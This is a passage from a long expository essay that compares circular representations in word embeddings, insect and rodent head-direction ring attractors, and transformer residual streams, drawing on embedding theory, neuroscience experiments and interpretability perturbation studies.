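The analysis begins with word embeddings, which are much simpler than transformers. An embedding method such as word2vec assigns one fixed vector to each word and has no layers or attention. To a good approximation, training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is as close as possible to the value of M for those two words.

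If we number the months from 0 to 11 and M depends only on the interval between two months, then March and April have the same value as December and January. We can then write M(i, j) = C(i − j), where C repeats every 12 steps and C(d) = C(−d). The 12 by 12 table of these values is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

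The embedding's coordinates come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that keep their proportions when we multiply them by the table. Take the list whose entry for month j is cos(2πkj/12), where k is a whole number. Multiplying it by the table gives, for month i,

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12).

Now write d for i − j. The cosine becomes cos(2πki/12 − 2πkd/12), which expands to

cos(2πki/12) cos(2πkd/12) + sin(2πki/12) sin(2πkd/12).

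When we add up over all d, the sine terms cancel, because C is the same at d and −d while the sine changes sign. The result is

λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ is the sum of C(d) cos(2πkd/12) over all twelve values of d.

So the table only multiplies the list by λₖ. A list of sines behaves in the same way and has the same λₖ.

The method scales each eigenvector by the square root of its λ and uses it as one coordinate. Once we subtract the average of the twelve vectors, month j has the coordinates

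√(λ₁/6) cos(2πj/12), √(λ₁/6) sin(2πj/12), √(λ₂/6) cos(4πj/12), √(λ₂/6) sin(4πj/12), …

The first two place the months on a circle in calendar order, 30° apart. The next two complete two cycles a year and bend the circle into the shape of a saddle's rim. In the data, M falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, so λ₁ is larger than the λs of the other patterns that vary over the year, and the plain circle is the most prominent shape. The derivation uses word counts and does not refer to seasons or the Earth's orbit.

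Karkada and colleagues checked the prediction on embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The month-by-month table was close to circulant, and the months lay near the predicted circle. "May" was an exception, because it is also a verb. They also examined the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The months formed a circle there too, and with this context the distortion of "May" faded over successive layers.

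The proof covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an empirical finding. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that no λ is negative, which is false for real data. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the coordinates better than their absolute sizes. Even so, the experiments show that a circle of months can arise without attention, recurrence or any calculation with dates.

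### Erasing the months from the table

Most surprisingly, the months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings without the counts that the derivation relies on. They describe the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In practice they edited the table, setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only as often as chance would predict. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, this changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

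Other words explain the recovery. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In theory, vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the method keeps the strongest patterns, and the time of year is one of them because it affects so many words.

In a further test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. The circle reappeared, but not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

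They account for this with a latent variable, a quantity that the text doesn't state but that influences which words appear. Let t be the time of year, and let each word i have a season tᵢ at which it is most common. The probability of the word at time t is then

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at 0 and averages out to zero over the year. Averaging over t gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

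where K measures how far the two words' seasonal patterns overlap. This depends only on the interval between their seasons, so a circulant table no longer has to be an assumption. It follows from the influence of t.

### Symmetries beyond the calendar

Moving every month forward by one leaves the table of month co-occurrences nearly unchanged. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries. They prove that whenever a family of operations leaves a set of words' co-occurrences unchanged, those operations determine which shapes the embeddings can take.

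They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations were transposition, which shifts all the notes by the same interval, and inversion, which turns a chord upside down and swaps major with minor. A table that obeyed both symmetries exactly, with 19 free numbers instead of 300, captured 82% of the variation in the real table. In the embeddings, major and minor chords lay on interleaved circles, ordered by the circle of fifths.

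Their other example is the night sky. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of one of these models, Mistral Large 2. After rotation, the activations matched the objects' true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. Word counts from four stargazing guides gave a weaker match, 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. A sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as long as the guides showed almost no trace of the sky's layout.

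The figure for the guides needs some caution, because Storan and colleagues picked these four from 24 astronomy books for word counts that already correlated with the true angles between objects. Still, the contrast with Wikipedia makes sense, since a guide for observers goes through the sky region by region and so names neighbouring stars close together. They acknowledge that their theory is limited, since many families of words have no such symmetry and the theorems concern embeddings, not the activations of large models.

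### Two readings of the circle

These results support two accounts of what a circle of months corresponds to. On the word-statistics account, the circle mirrors just the patterns in text, and it resembles the calendar only because those patterns do. Williams warns about this possibility in general, citing a finding by Abdou and colleagues that text-only models' activations for colour words partly match the arrangement of the colours themselves. A model might use only how people write about "turquoise" and "navy", and the match with real colours would be a side effect.

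Some details in Karkada and colleagues' data favour this reading, because the geometry follows the text where the text differs from the world. They embedded the years from 1700 to 2020 as well as the months, and the curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has many articles about the war years, though they were the same length as other years. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model receives each digit as a separate token.

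On the season reading, the circle tracks the time of year through text. Snow falls in winter, people ski on it, and writers mention skiing and December together, so the training data carry traces of the seasons. The erasure experiment fits this account well, since the months recovered their order from words for weather and leisure. If the seasons were different, words would appear together at different rates. Texts from Australia, for example, presumably mention skiing and July together more often.

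Williams sees a serious obstacle to a similar indirect link. We often use words when the things they refer to are absent, and we write about the past, the future and events that never happened. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The obstacle is smaller for an arrangement that millions of texts have shaped together. An article about skiing written in July doesn't undo the connection between skiing and winter. But it does show that t measures the season a passage is about, which need not be the season in which someone wrote it.

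Karkada and colleagues go further and say that models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone. Their evidence shows that the arrangement of the words matches an arrangement in the world, and it helps explain why. But "grounding" seems premature, because whether the match gives the circle content about the world depends on how the model uses the circle.

A statistical origin does not by itself count against content either, though a critic may still call the circle a by-product. Karkada and colleagues note that the firing pattern of grid cells looks like the sum of a few waves, and suggest that a network that learned to predict an animal's next position from its past paths would produce such waves. If something similar happens in the brain, grid cells also get their pattern from regularities in experience, yet few neuroscientists would conclude that they have nothing to do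 with space.

### Separating the readings

Taube and colleagues had a comparable problem, because a cell might have responded to the direction of the head or to the sight of the card. The rats' movement around the cylinder made it possible to tell which. In a language model, the calendar and the word counts usually agree, so an experimenter has to create cases where they differ.

Williams's proposal, described earlier for capital cities, does this by adjusting the model's activations towards one structure and then the other. Tightening the correspondence that the model exploits should improve performance more than tightening the other one, and loosening it should reduce performance more.

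The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. For a model trained only to predict the next token, the experimenter should check whether the actual continuation becomes more probable. If the model was also trained on people's ratings of its answers for qualities such as honesty, the experimenter should check whether the answers become more accurate.

Years suit the experiment better than weekdays because it needs two structures that differ. If a language model's activations for years show the same kinks as the word embeddings, an experimenter could smooth out the kinks or exaggerate them. If the model relies on the even spacing of years, smoothing should improve its answers to questions such as how long ago something happened. If it relies on the word statistics, smoothing should help less and might make them worse.

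Of the experiments Williams discusses, the 2023 study of city locations by Chen, Gan and colleagues is the closest to his test, and it varied only the fit to real geography. The experiment that erased the months from the table changed the counts before the embeddings existed and examined the resulting shape without giving the embeddings a task, so it is not a version of his test.

### Text as a subject, and inputs other than text

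The two readings differ only when the supposed content lies outside the text. The number of characters in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues studied, is a property of the text the model is processing, so a model limited to text is as well connected to it as a fly is to the stripe on its screen. Bach's chords are similar for a model trained on scores, because the order of the chords is a fact about the music.

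Cameras and other sensors would connect a model to the world in a different way. Williams mentions SayCan, in which a language model directs a robot. When told about a spilled drink, the model works out steps such as finding a sponge and wiping up the spill, and the robot carries them out. But adding a camera would not guarantee that images affect a circle the model had learned from text, so researchers would need to check. If a picture of a snowy street in Norway moved the model's activation towards January on the same circle that the month names use, the circle would have a link to the season that didn't depend on anyone naming a month.

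Images would do less to connect the weekday circle to the actual day, since a street looks much the same on Wednesday as on Thursday. A clock would be more useful, and even a text-only model can get the date from one if software writes it into each prompt. The model's position on the circle would then depend on the actual day.

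## How a ring of neurons holds a direction

When a fly stands still in the dark, with no landmarks to see, its bump of activity can stay in place for half a minute. A single neuron usually couldn't hold the direction that long, because the effect of past input on it fades within a fraction of a second. Theorists therefore look for the memory in the connections between neurons. In a ring attractor, the neurons in the bump excite one another enough to keep firing after the outside signal stops.

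### The rate equation

Noorman and colleagues use a standard equation for such a network. Let θⱼ be the preferred direction of neuron j, and hⱼ the total input it receives. In a ring of N neurons,

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ W(θⱼ − θₖ) φ(hₖ) + I.

The left side is the rate at which the neuron's input changes, multiplied by a time constant τ, which is 0.1 seconds in this model. The term −hⱼ makes the input decay. Alone, it would reduce hⱼ to 37% of its starting value in 0.1 seconds and to below 1% in half a second. The sum is the input from the rest of the ring. Here φ(hₖ) is the firing rate of neuron k, which equals hₖ when hₖ is positive and 0 otherwise, and W is the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j. I is input from outside the ring. In the simplest case it is the same for every neuron, so it carries no information about direction.

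The connections follow the rule

W(θⱼ − θₖ) = E cos(θⱼ − θₖ) − G,

where G is inhibition that every neuron sends to all the others, and E strengthens excitation between neurons with similar directions. W depends only on the difference between two directions, so the neurons at 10° and 30° affect each other exactly as those at 200° and 220° do.

Suppose that the ring has very many neurons and that E = 4, G = π and I = 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Then the pattern hⱼ = cos(θⱼ − ψ) is a steady bump centred on the angle ψ. Only the half of the ring within 90° of ψ has positive input and fires. The average firing rate round the whole ring is 1/π, so the inhibition is −π × 1/π = −1. The excitation works out at 4 × ¼ cos(θⱼ − ψ), or cos(θⱼ − ψ). Adding the outside input gives

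−1 + cos(θⱼ − ψ) + 1 = cos(θⱼ − ψ),

which is hⱼ again. Decay and input cancel at every neuron, so the bump stays as it is.

### One bump, every angle

The calculation works for any value of ψ, and the reason is the symmetry of the connections. Take any steady pattern h*(θ) and turn it by an angle α, so that the neuron at θ now has the input h*(θ − α). The recurrent input to that neuron is the average, over all directions θ′, of

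W(θ − θ′) φ(h*(θ′ − α)).

If we write θ″ for θ′ − α, this becomes the average over θ″ of

W((θ − α) − θ″) φ(h*(θ″)),

which is the input that the neuron at θ − α received before the turn. The turned pattern is therefore steady too. A disturbance to it also develops just as the same disturbance to the original would, only turned by α, so if one bump is stable, all of them are. The stable states form a closed ring with one state for each angle.

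The argument works only if the activity forms a bump. If every neuron fired at the same rate, rotating the pattern would change nothing, so there would be only one state. When all the neurons in this network are active, the connections turn a small ripple of height r in the firing rates around the ring into an input ripple of height Er/2. If E is below 2, the ripple dies away, and if E is above 2, it grows until inhibition silences part of the ring, leaving a bump.

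A visible landmark breaks the symmetry by adding input that is strongest at one angle, and the bump moves there. When the landmark disappears, all angles are equal again and the bump stays at its last position.

### Pushes off the ring and along it

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disturbance to such a network. A push off the ring changes the bump's shape or size, and the network corrects the change. A push along the ring moves the bump to a different angle without changing its shape, and the bump stays there because the new state is as stable as the old one.

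Suppose the bump sits at 90° with a peak of 1. In one trial, an outside signal briefly raises the whole bump by 10%. In another, it shifts the bump by 10°. The equation gives the following results, with the first trial's peaks rounded.

| Time after the push | Raised bump: height of peak | Turned bump: angle of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.10 | 100° |
| 0.1 s | 1.04 | 100° |
| 0.2 s | 1.02 | 100° |
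| 0.5 s | 1.003 | 100° |
| 1 s | 1.00 | 100° |

The raised bump shrinks because more firing brings more inhibition. Nothing opposes the turn.

Most real disturbances change both the height and the direction of the bump. For example, adding 0.176 sin(θ − 90°) to the bump cos(θ − 90°) gives 1.015 cos(θ − 100°). The extra height of 0.015 then disappears, but the 10° turn remains.

This is why noise makes the angle wander. Neurons fire irregularly, and each irregularity nudges the bump. The network removes the part of each nudge that points off the ring but keeps the part along it. Suppose the bump moves 1° every 0.1 seconds, with either direction equally likely. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 10° after 10 seconds (100 steps) and 20° after 40 seconds (400 steps). In Noorman and colleagues' simulations with noise, the variance of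 the error likewise grew in proportion to time after about 10 seconds.

Uneven connections cause a different error. If some neurons have slightly stronger connections than others, the ring is no longer exactly symmetric, and the bump slides towards a few favoured angles. In *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025) use "drift" only for this predictable movement and call random movement "diffusion". Deliberately creating a small set of favoured angles can reduce diffusion, because noise can't easily dislodge the bump from them, but the network can then hold fewer states.

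### How few neurons are enough

The symmetry argument guarantees a steady bump at every angle only if there is a neuron for every angle. With six neurons spaced 60° apart, it guarantees only six positions, also 60° apart. Theorists had therefore assumed that in a small network the bump would slide to the nearest of a few stable positions.

Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring can avoid this. In a network of N neurons, N − 3 particular values of E make every angle equally stable, so a ring with this kind of connection needs at least four neurons. For six neurons the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. As the bump moves, one neuron must start firing just as another stops, and this exchange leaves the bump undisturbed only if the connections have exactly the right strength.

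If E is 6 instead, the six-neuron ring has six resting angles, with an unstable angle halfway between each neighboring pair. According to their formulas, the distance from a nearby resting angle is multiplied by e⁻⁵ᵗ after t seconds. A bump that starts 10° away would be 3.7° away after 0.2 seconds and less than 1° away after half a second, so the ring can hold only six directions for long. Larger rings tolerate larger errors in E and resist noise better.

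To see how the real circuit behaves, they recorded the compass neurons of ten flies walking on a ball in darkness, for up to five 20-minute trials each. Whenever a fly stood still for more than 0.3 seconds, they compared the bump's position at the start and end of the pause. Most changes were close to zero, and the bump showed no sign of sliding to a fixed set of angles. They don't know whether the fly relies on the fine tuning their model requires, and they suspect that properties of the individual neurons help explain why the fly's bump is steadier than the model's.

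Earlier work had suggested that the fly's circuit doesn't need much tuning. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, simulated 60 neuron types with connections based on the fly's anatomy. The model produced a bump that persisted without input over a wide range of connection strengths. But keeping a bump going takes much less precision than keeping it at exactly the right angle. Kakaria and de Bivort were looking for the general behaviour of a ring attractor, and the bump in their model sometimes shifted by itself in darkness.

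Different insects have also evolved different compromises. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, simulated the compass circuits of the fruit fly and the desert locust based on their anatomy. The locust's counterpart to the fly's doughnut is a crescent with separate ends, but its connections still form a ring. The fly's circuit responded faster to turns but tolerated less noise than the locust's.

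### Pushing the fly's bump

A bump could persist in the dark for other reasons. For example, each neuron might hold its own activity for a while, or the compass neurons might only copy a bump that another circuit maintains. To find out, an experimenter has to move the bump directly. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017, *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*) did this in flies that beat their wings with their heads fixed under a microscope.

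The flies' compass neurons contained two added proteins. One glowed when a neuron was active, and the other made the neuron fire in response to light. The researchers used a single laser, at low power to record activity and at high power to stimulate one small part of the ring. In 13 flies, they switched off the visual scene and stimulated one of eight positions for about a second. A new bump formed there, while the original one weakened and disappeared. When the stimulation ended, the new bump settled to the height of a natural one. It then stayed in place for several seconds or moved slowly away.

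The stimulation made the bump abnormally strong and moved it. The extra strength disappeared but the new position lasted, which shows both kinds of stability. Because the researchers had altered the compass neurons themselves and the circuit kept the new position, these neurons must be part of the ring attractor rather than just copying its activity.

The researchers also tested why only one bump survives. They stimulated one position with a laser at a fixed power of 18.4 milliwatts and a second position at powers from 0 to 83 milliwatts. Above a certain power, the second bump always suppressed the first. This suggests that the neurons inhibit one another. If the original bump had instead disappeared because it lost its visual input, a bump sustained by the laser should have survived.

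A network in which neurons compete without any special links between neighbours could also keep a single bump, but noise would make that bump vanish and reappear far away. In the flies, the bump moved gradually, as it would in a ring attractor. The researchers excluded trials in which they detected no bump during the first 1.5 seconds after stimulation, so the results can't show how often the bump fails altogether.

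The cosine rule for W fits the fly poorly. With cosine connections, the bump should need a stronger signal to jump to a distant position than to a nearer one. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the laser power needed for jumps of 90° and 180°. This result fits better with short-range excitation and equal inhibition everywhere. These connections also depend only on the difference between directions, so the symmetry argument still applies.

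In the Simons Foundation article *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, who led the study with Shaul Druckmann, called the fly circuit the "clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor". He has a stake in the claim, but few other circuits let researchers write in a bump of activity and watch what happens. According to the same article, nobody had definitive evidence of where such a ring might be in the rat's brain.

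### Mice awake and asleep

In mammals, the best evidence comes from sleep, when the head-direction system has no sights or turns to follow. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* describes recordings from the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice as they foraged in open enclosures and then slept. The analysis treated the cells' joint activity at each moment as a point and looked for the shape the points formed, without using the direction of the mouse's head. The points formed a ring both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep. Pairs of cells that fired together while the mice were awake also fired together while they slept.

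*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* compares the position of the activity on the ring with the measured direction of the head. In waking mice, both gave the same tuning curves. In REM sleep, the position drifted as though the mouse were turning, although its head did not turn with it.

If a circuit needed sensory input to arrange its activity in a ring, it would lose that arrangement during sleep. This evidence is still weaker than the evidence from flies, because nobody perturbed the ring's activity, so another part of the brain might produce the ring and send it to both regions.

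Recordings from waking animals give even weaker evidence for a ring attractor. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* reports a model fitted to the activity of the mouse thalamus, with the measured head direction supplied at every moment. The model had one stable state for each direction, and together these states made a ring. It accounts well for the cells' tuning, but the current direction determines where the activity settles, whereas in an ideal ring attractor the activity could settle at any angle. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart as long as the animal can see and move.

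### Which claim this evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the vehicle claim, that the neurons' activity forms a single state. The ring allows only one bump and restores its shape, and in the fly, the compass neurons maintain a bump that experimenters have placed on the ring. The bump's position is therefore a real variable in the circuit, not just a convenient summary of many separate neurons.

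The ring's shape and stability do little to show what it represents. Kim and colleagues could place a bump at any of eight positions, but to learn which heading it stood for, they had to compare its position with the visual scene, separately for each fly. Similarly, an analyst who had only the recordings from sleeping mice would find a closed loop but could not tell whether it stood for head direction or the phase of some bodily rhythm. Connecting the loop with head direction required recordings of the neurons' tuning in waking mice.

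Kim and colleagues argue that a ring with room for only one bump of activity suits heading, since a fly can face only one way at a time. This bears indirectly on the ring's content because the one-bump limit helps rule out alternatives such as the layout of the landmarks. But it leaves many others, since such a ring could just as easily represent the time shown by a clock.

A ring can also hold its state well but represent the wrong direction. In *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018) recorded head-direction cells in rat pups whose eyes hadn't opened. The direction signal was unstable, and they traced this to input to the circuit that understated how fast the head was turning, so the signal moved less far than the head with each turn.

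### Representing what isn't there

The bump's persistence might matter directly to the status claim, that the bump is a representation and not merely a detector. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that a system needs representations when it has to deal with things that aren't always present to it, because something inside the system must stand in for them. Andy Clark and Rick Grush developed a similar idea with the control of movement. Signals from a moving arm reach the brain too late to guide a fast reach, so the brain may use an inner model of the arm to predict them. Paweł Gładziejewski has a similar condition, that a representation must be able to guide action while cut off from its target.

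The fly's bump seems to be exactly what these philosophers require, because it keeps its position in the dark after the landmark has gone. A thermometer, by contrast, stops indicating a room's temperature soon after we carry it out.

However, a fly in the dark still has a heading and has lost only the visual evidence of it. If a state only has to outlast the signal that set it, the bump meets the requirement, but so does a footprint in mud. If the thing represented has to be absent, the fly in the dark doesn't test the requirement. Sleeping mice come closer, because the direction on the ring isn't the direction of the head. But they aren't steering by it, so the sleep recordings can't satisfy the part of Gładziejewski's condition that concerns guiding action.

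Persistence alone is therefore not enough for representation, as Artiga's body clock example also suggests, and it may not be necessary either. On a teleosemantic account, the frog's visual state can represent food, and misrepresent a pellet as food, even if it occurs only while something is moving in front of the frog.

A defender can answer that the condition requires only an ability, which a fly can have without ever being in the dark. But two flies could be watching a stripe, with their compass neurons firing identically and steering them in the same way, even though the bump would survive in only one of them if the light went out. The defender has to say that only that fly represents its heading, though the difference affects nothing that either fly is now doing.

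It seems better to treat the ability as making a representation more useful. It lets the fly keep its bearings when a landmark passes out of view, and it gives researchers a good reason to mention the bump when they explain behaviour in the dark. We could reserve the word "representation" for states with this ability, but the word would then mark a difference in what the states can do, and we would need another word for the second fly's bump.

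### Grid cells as a check

Grid cells would be among the brain's clearest cases of content if evidence of an attractor were enough to settle the question. The ring theory extends easily to them. If the connections depend only on differences in two independent angles, the symmetry argument works for each angle separately, and the steady states form a torus. Gardner and colleagues found this shape in the activity of rat grid cells during both waking and REM sleep. When a rat enters a new enclosure, the lattices of a module's cells can shift and turn, but they mostly do so together, so two cells that fired at neighbouring spots in the old enclosure tend to do the same in the new one. Fixed connections between the cells would explain this. If each cell followed only its own inputs, we would not expect them to shift together.

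Neuroscientists still disagree about what grid cells represent. A module's state repeats at every lattice step, so no single module can specify the animal's position. A module might instead represent the distance and direction the animal has travelled, and several modules together might specify where it is. Chen and colleagues note that walls can distort the lattice, which is hard to explain if grid cells provide an undistorted measure of distance. They also note that losing visual input can strongly impair the cells' firing, which is hard to explain if the cells mainly add up the animal's own movements.

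Cotteret and colleagues say that the same code could store any continuous variable that matters for behaviour, not only position. They explain its repeating pattern as a solution to the trade-off between holding each state firmly and holding many states. A neuron that fires in many places along a track switches on and off many times as the animal walks, rather than once, so the neurons' joint activity follows a much longer path. More stable states then fit along the path while staying far enough apart that noise doesn't knock the network from one to the next. In their simulation, 4,096 neurons held a position on a one-metre track to the nearest millimetre, even though 10% of the neurons took a random state at each time step.

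The torus is compatible with all of these proposals, so it can't settle what moves the state or what uses it, which is where they differ. Head direction is less controversial, even though the evidence for an attractor in mammals is no better, because recordings plainly show that each state of the ring corresponds to one direction of the head.

### A compass without a memory

For the removal test, suppose a fly's compass neurons had no connections with one another, and each received a signal from the eyes that was strongest at its preferred heading. The recurrent term in the equation would disappear, leaving decay and present input. While the fly could see, a bump would still follow its heading. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the bump would lag by about 9° during a turn of 90° a second, and in the dark it would disappear within half a second.

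Taube and colleagues linked head-direction cells to heading by recording from rats that moved about in view of a white card. The recordings would have looked much the same if the cells could signal direction only while a landmark was visible.

The unconnected compass has one fault that affects its content. If the fly saw two identical stripes, two bumps might form, and the activity would begin to look like a map of stripes. Kakaria and de Bivort point out that in the real fly, the bump locks on to one of the two stripes and occasionally jumps to the other.

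But we can remove the memory and keep the single bump. In the rate equation, the height of the steady bump is πI/G, so it depends on the background input I, which carries no information about direction. Suppose this input came only from the eyes, so it stopped in the dark. In the light, the neurons would excite and inhibit one another as before and keep one bump. In the dark, I would fall to 0 and the bump would fade.

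Philosophers who require a representation to persist after contact with its object is lost would say that this fly no longer represents its heading. On the other accounts it still does, provided that it steers by the bump and that the circuit has the right history where the account requires one. We would have to give up only the claim that the bump represents the fly's heading in the dark.

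## Whether a transformer holds a point on a circle

The fly keeps its heading in the dark because the neurons in the bump go on exciting one another. A language model can use the word "Wednesday" hundreds of words after reading it, so it must keep the information somewhere too. To compare the two, we need to know where a transformer keeps it and what happens when something disturbs it.

### One pass and many passes

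Within a single pass, a transformer is feedforward, because no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. Some researchers treat depth as a kind of time, so that the vector moves a little at each layer as the fly's bump moves from moment to moment. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) do this in *Transformer Dynamics*, while granting that transformers lack the built-in dynamics of recurrent networks. One difference is that the ring applies the same rule at every moment because its connections stay the same, while each transformer layer has its own weights, so layer 11 may move a state that layer 10 left alone. Looped transformers, which some researchers are trying out, run the same layers several times, but GPT-2, Mistral 7B and the Llama models do not.

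When a model generates text, the same layers process their own output, so the model and its growing text together form a recurrent system. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) call a token's path through the layers in one pass a vertical trajectory, and the sequence of the newest token's states at one layer, from pass to pass, a horizontal trajectory.

This loop carries very little information. Suppose the newest token's vector lies 5° past the Wednesday point at layer 10. The next pass starts from the vector that the model looks up for the new token, so the 5° can affect that pass only if attention reads the earlier token's vector.

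Attention can do that at every layer. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a later pass can't change the earlier tokens' vectors. The software that runs the model therefore usually saves what attention needs from those vectors in a key-value cache. The cache only saves time, because the model could compute the same numbers again from the text.

### Holding a value by leaving it alone

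The cache holds a value by keeping an unchanged copy. The residual stream can do the same from layer to layer. Let p be a token's position in the weekday plane, the two dimensions that contain the circle, and let u₁, u₂, … be the updates that later layers add to the token's vector. After n more layers the position is

p + Pu₁ + Pu₂ + … + Puₙ,

where P picks out the part of each update that lies in the plane. If no later layer writes into the plane, every term after p is zero and the position stays the same. Unlike the ring's equation, this sum has no decay term. A fly needs a mechanism to remember its heading, whereas a transformer needs one to forget the day.

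The copy may not be perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the stream as a shared channel to which many components add. Their features are only nearly at right angles, so updates to other features can slightly shift the weekday position.

A copy and an attractor respond differently to a nudge. Let d be a small displacement of the state. After one more layer it becomes

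d + Jd,

where J describes how the layer's update changes in response to d. For an unchanged copy, J is zero, so every displacement stays as it was. For a ring attractor, Jd cancels part of any displacement off the circle and is zero for a displacement along it. If each layer removed 20% of the displacement off the circle, 11% would be left after ten layers, and a displacement along the circle would still be there in full.

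This difference doesn't seem to affect content. Suppose an engineer replaced the fly's ring with an electronic register that stored the heading as a number and left it unchanged until the next signal arrived. If the fly steered by the register as it had steered by the bump, we would have no reason to deny that the register represents the fly's heading.

A ring attractor corrects the shape of the bump, but not its angle. When Kim and colleagues used a laser to impose an angle unrelated to the fly's heading, the ring kept that angle. One might see this correction as a step towards the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong, but it ensures only that the state is a well-formed angle, whether or not that angle is correct.

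A fly in the dark can no longer see its landmark, but a transformer can keep copying from the word "Wednesday" as long as the text fits in the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can take in at once. When the text outgrows the window, the word drops out all at once, whereas the fly's estimate of its heading gets worse gradually.

### Pushing a state and following it

Transformers might restore their states as well as copy them. Early experiments on this measured only the end of the model. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps between the vectors that two prompts produce after the first layer, and measured how far the vector after the last layer shifted. With unrelated prompts, the last-layer vector hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. In untrained models, its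 shift was nearly proportional to the distance moved after the first layer. The jump became sharper with training and with model size, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They call the flat stretches stable regions. These regions show that a small difference after the first layer has little effect after the last, but they don't show whether any layer moved the state back.

Fernando and Guitchounts tracked the last token's vector through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They found the two directions in which this vector varied most over many texts and layers. Then they ran the model on a single prompt, the computer's refusal to Dave in the film *2001*, and replaced the vector at a chosen layer with points from a grid, typically ten by ten, in the plane of those two directions. The vector returned closer to its undisturbed path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23 than after replacements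 at layers 0 and 31.

The paper uses plots to describe the recovery and gives no rate. Its abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, although layers 7, 15 and 23 are spread across most of the model. Each replacement also set everything outside the plane to its average value, which disturbed thousands of dimensions. The paper acknowledges that such large changes may not show how a model responds to subtler ones.

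Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made a gentler change to the chat version of the same model. They added a vector for a concept, such as "origami", to the tokens of one sentence and compared each later layer with the same layer in an undisturbed run. The component of the difference along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the two runs rose back towards 1.

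The cosine could rise without any repair, because the residual stream grows longer as layers add to it. If a vector of length 10 receives a push of length 3 at right angles, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.96. If the stream then grows to length 50 and the push stays the same, the cosine is 0.998. The shrinking along the added vector is better evidence of repair, since growth alone can't produce it. But this shrinkage is only along one direction, and later layers may have rotated the push into another.

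Attention also passed information about the disturbance to other tokens before it faded. In a test with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. In layers 20 to 31, the heads did so 37% of the time on average, against 20% by chance. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model which of ten sentences they had altered, it was right up to 88% of the time for injections at layer 2, but no better than chance for injections at layer 11 or later. A disturbance can therefore fade at one token while its effects remain at another.

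The most exact figures come from Guda's *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (August 2026). Guda set aside the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to the token a model is about to predict, then took the few remaining directions along which the vectors for 224 short-answer prompts differed most. An eighth of the way through each of ten instruction-tuned models, Guda rotated the part of the vector in these directions by an average of 101.7°.

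By the second-to-last layer, this part was 0.19° to 1.72° from its original direction in seven dense models, which send every token through the same feed-forward networks. Recovery was mostly weaker in models that choose among several feed-forward networks for each token. The remaining angle was 4.30° in Mixtral and 4.70° in GPT-OSS 120B. On a more varied set of prompts, it was about 30° in GPT-OSS 120B.

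This repair need not involve an attractor. The rotation changed only about four dimensions and left thousands alone, so later layers could have recomputed the rotated part from the intact ones, much as someone can work out a smudged word from the rest of the sentence.

### Where a state would settle

Researchers can also look for the places where a state would come to rest, without disturbing it and waiting. In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) searched for critical directions, along which a layer's update changes a state's length but doesn't turn it. A critical direction is an attractor if all small turns away from it shrink, a repeller if they all grow, and a saddle if some shrink and others grow.

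Of 111 candidate points where a state could pause in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, 91 were saddles, 11 were repellers and 9 were attractors. The main text of the same paper reports nearly the same share of saddle-like candidates, 116 out of 140. On these figures, most of the candidates wouldn't hold a state.

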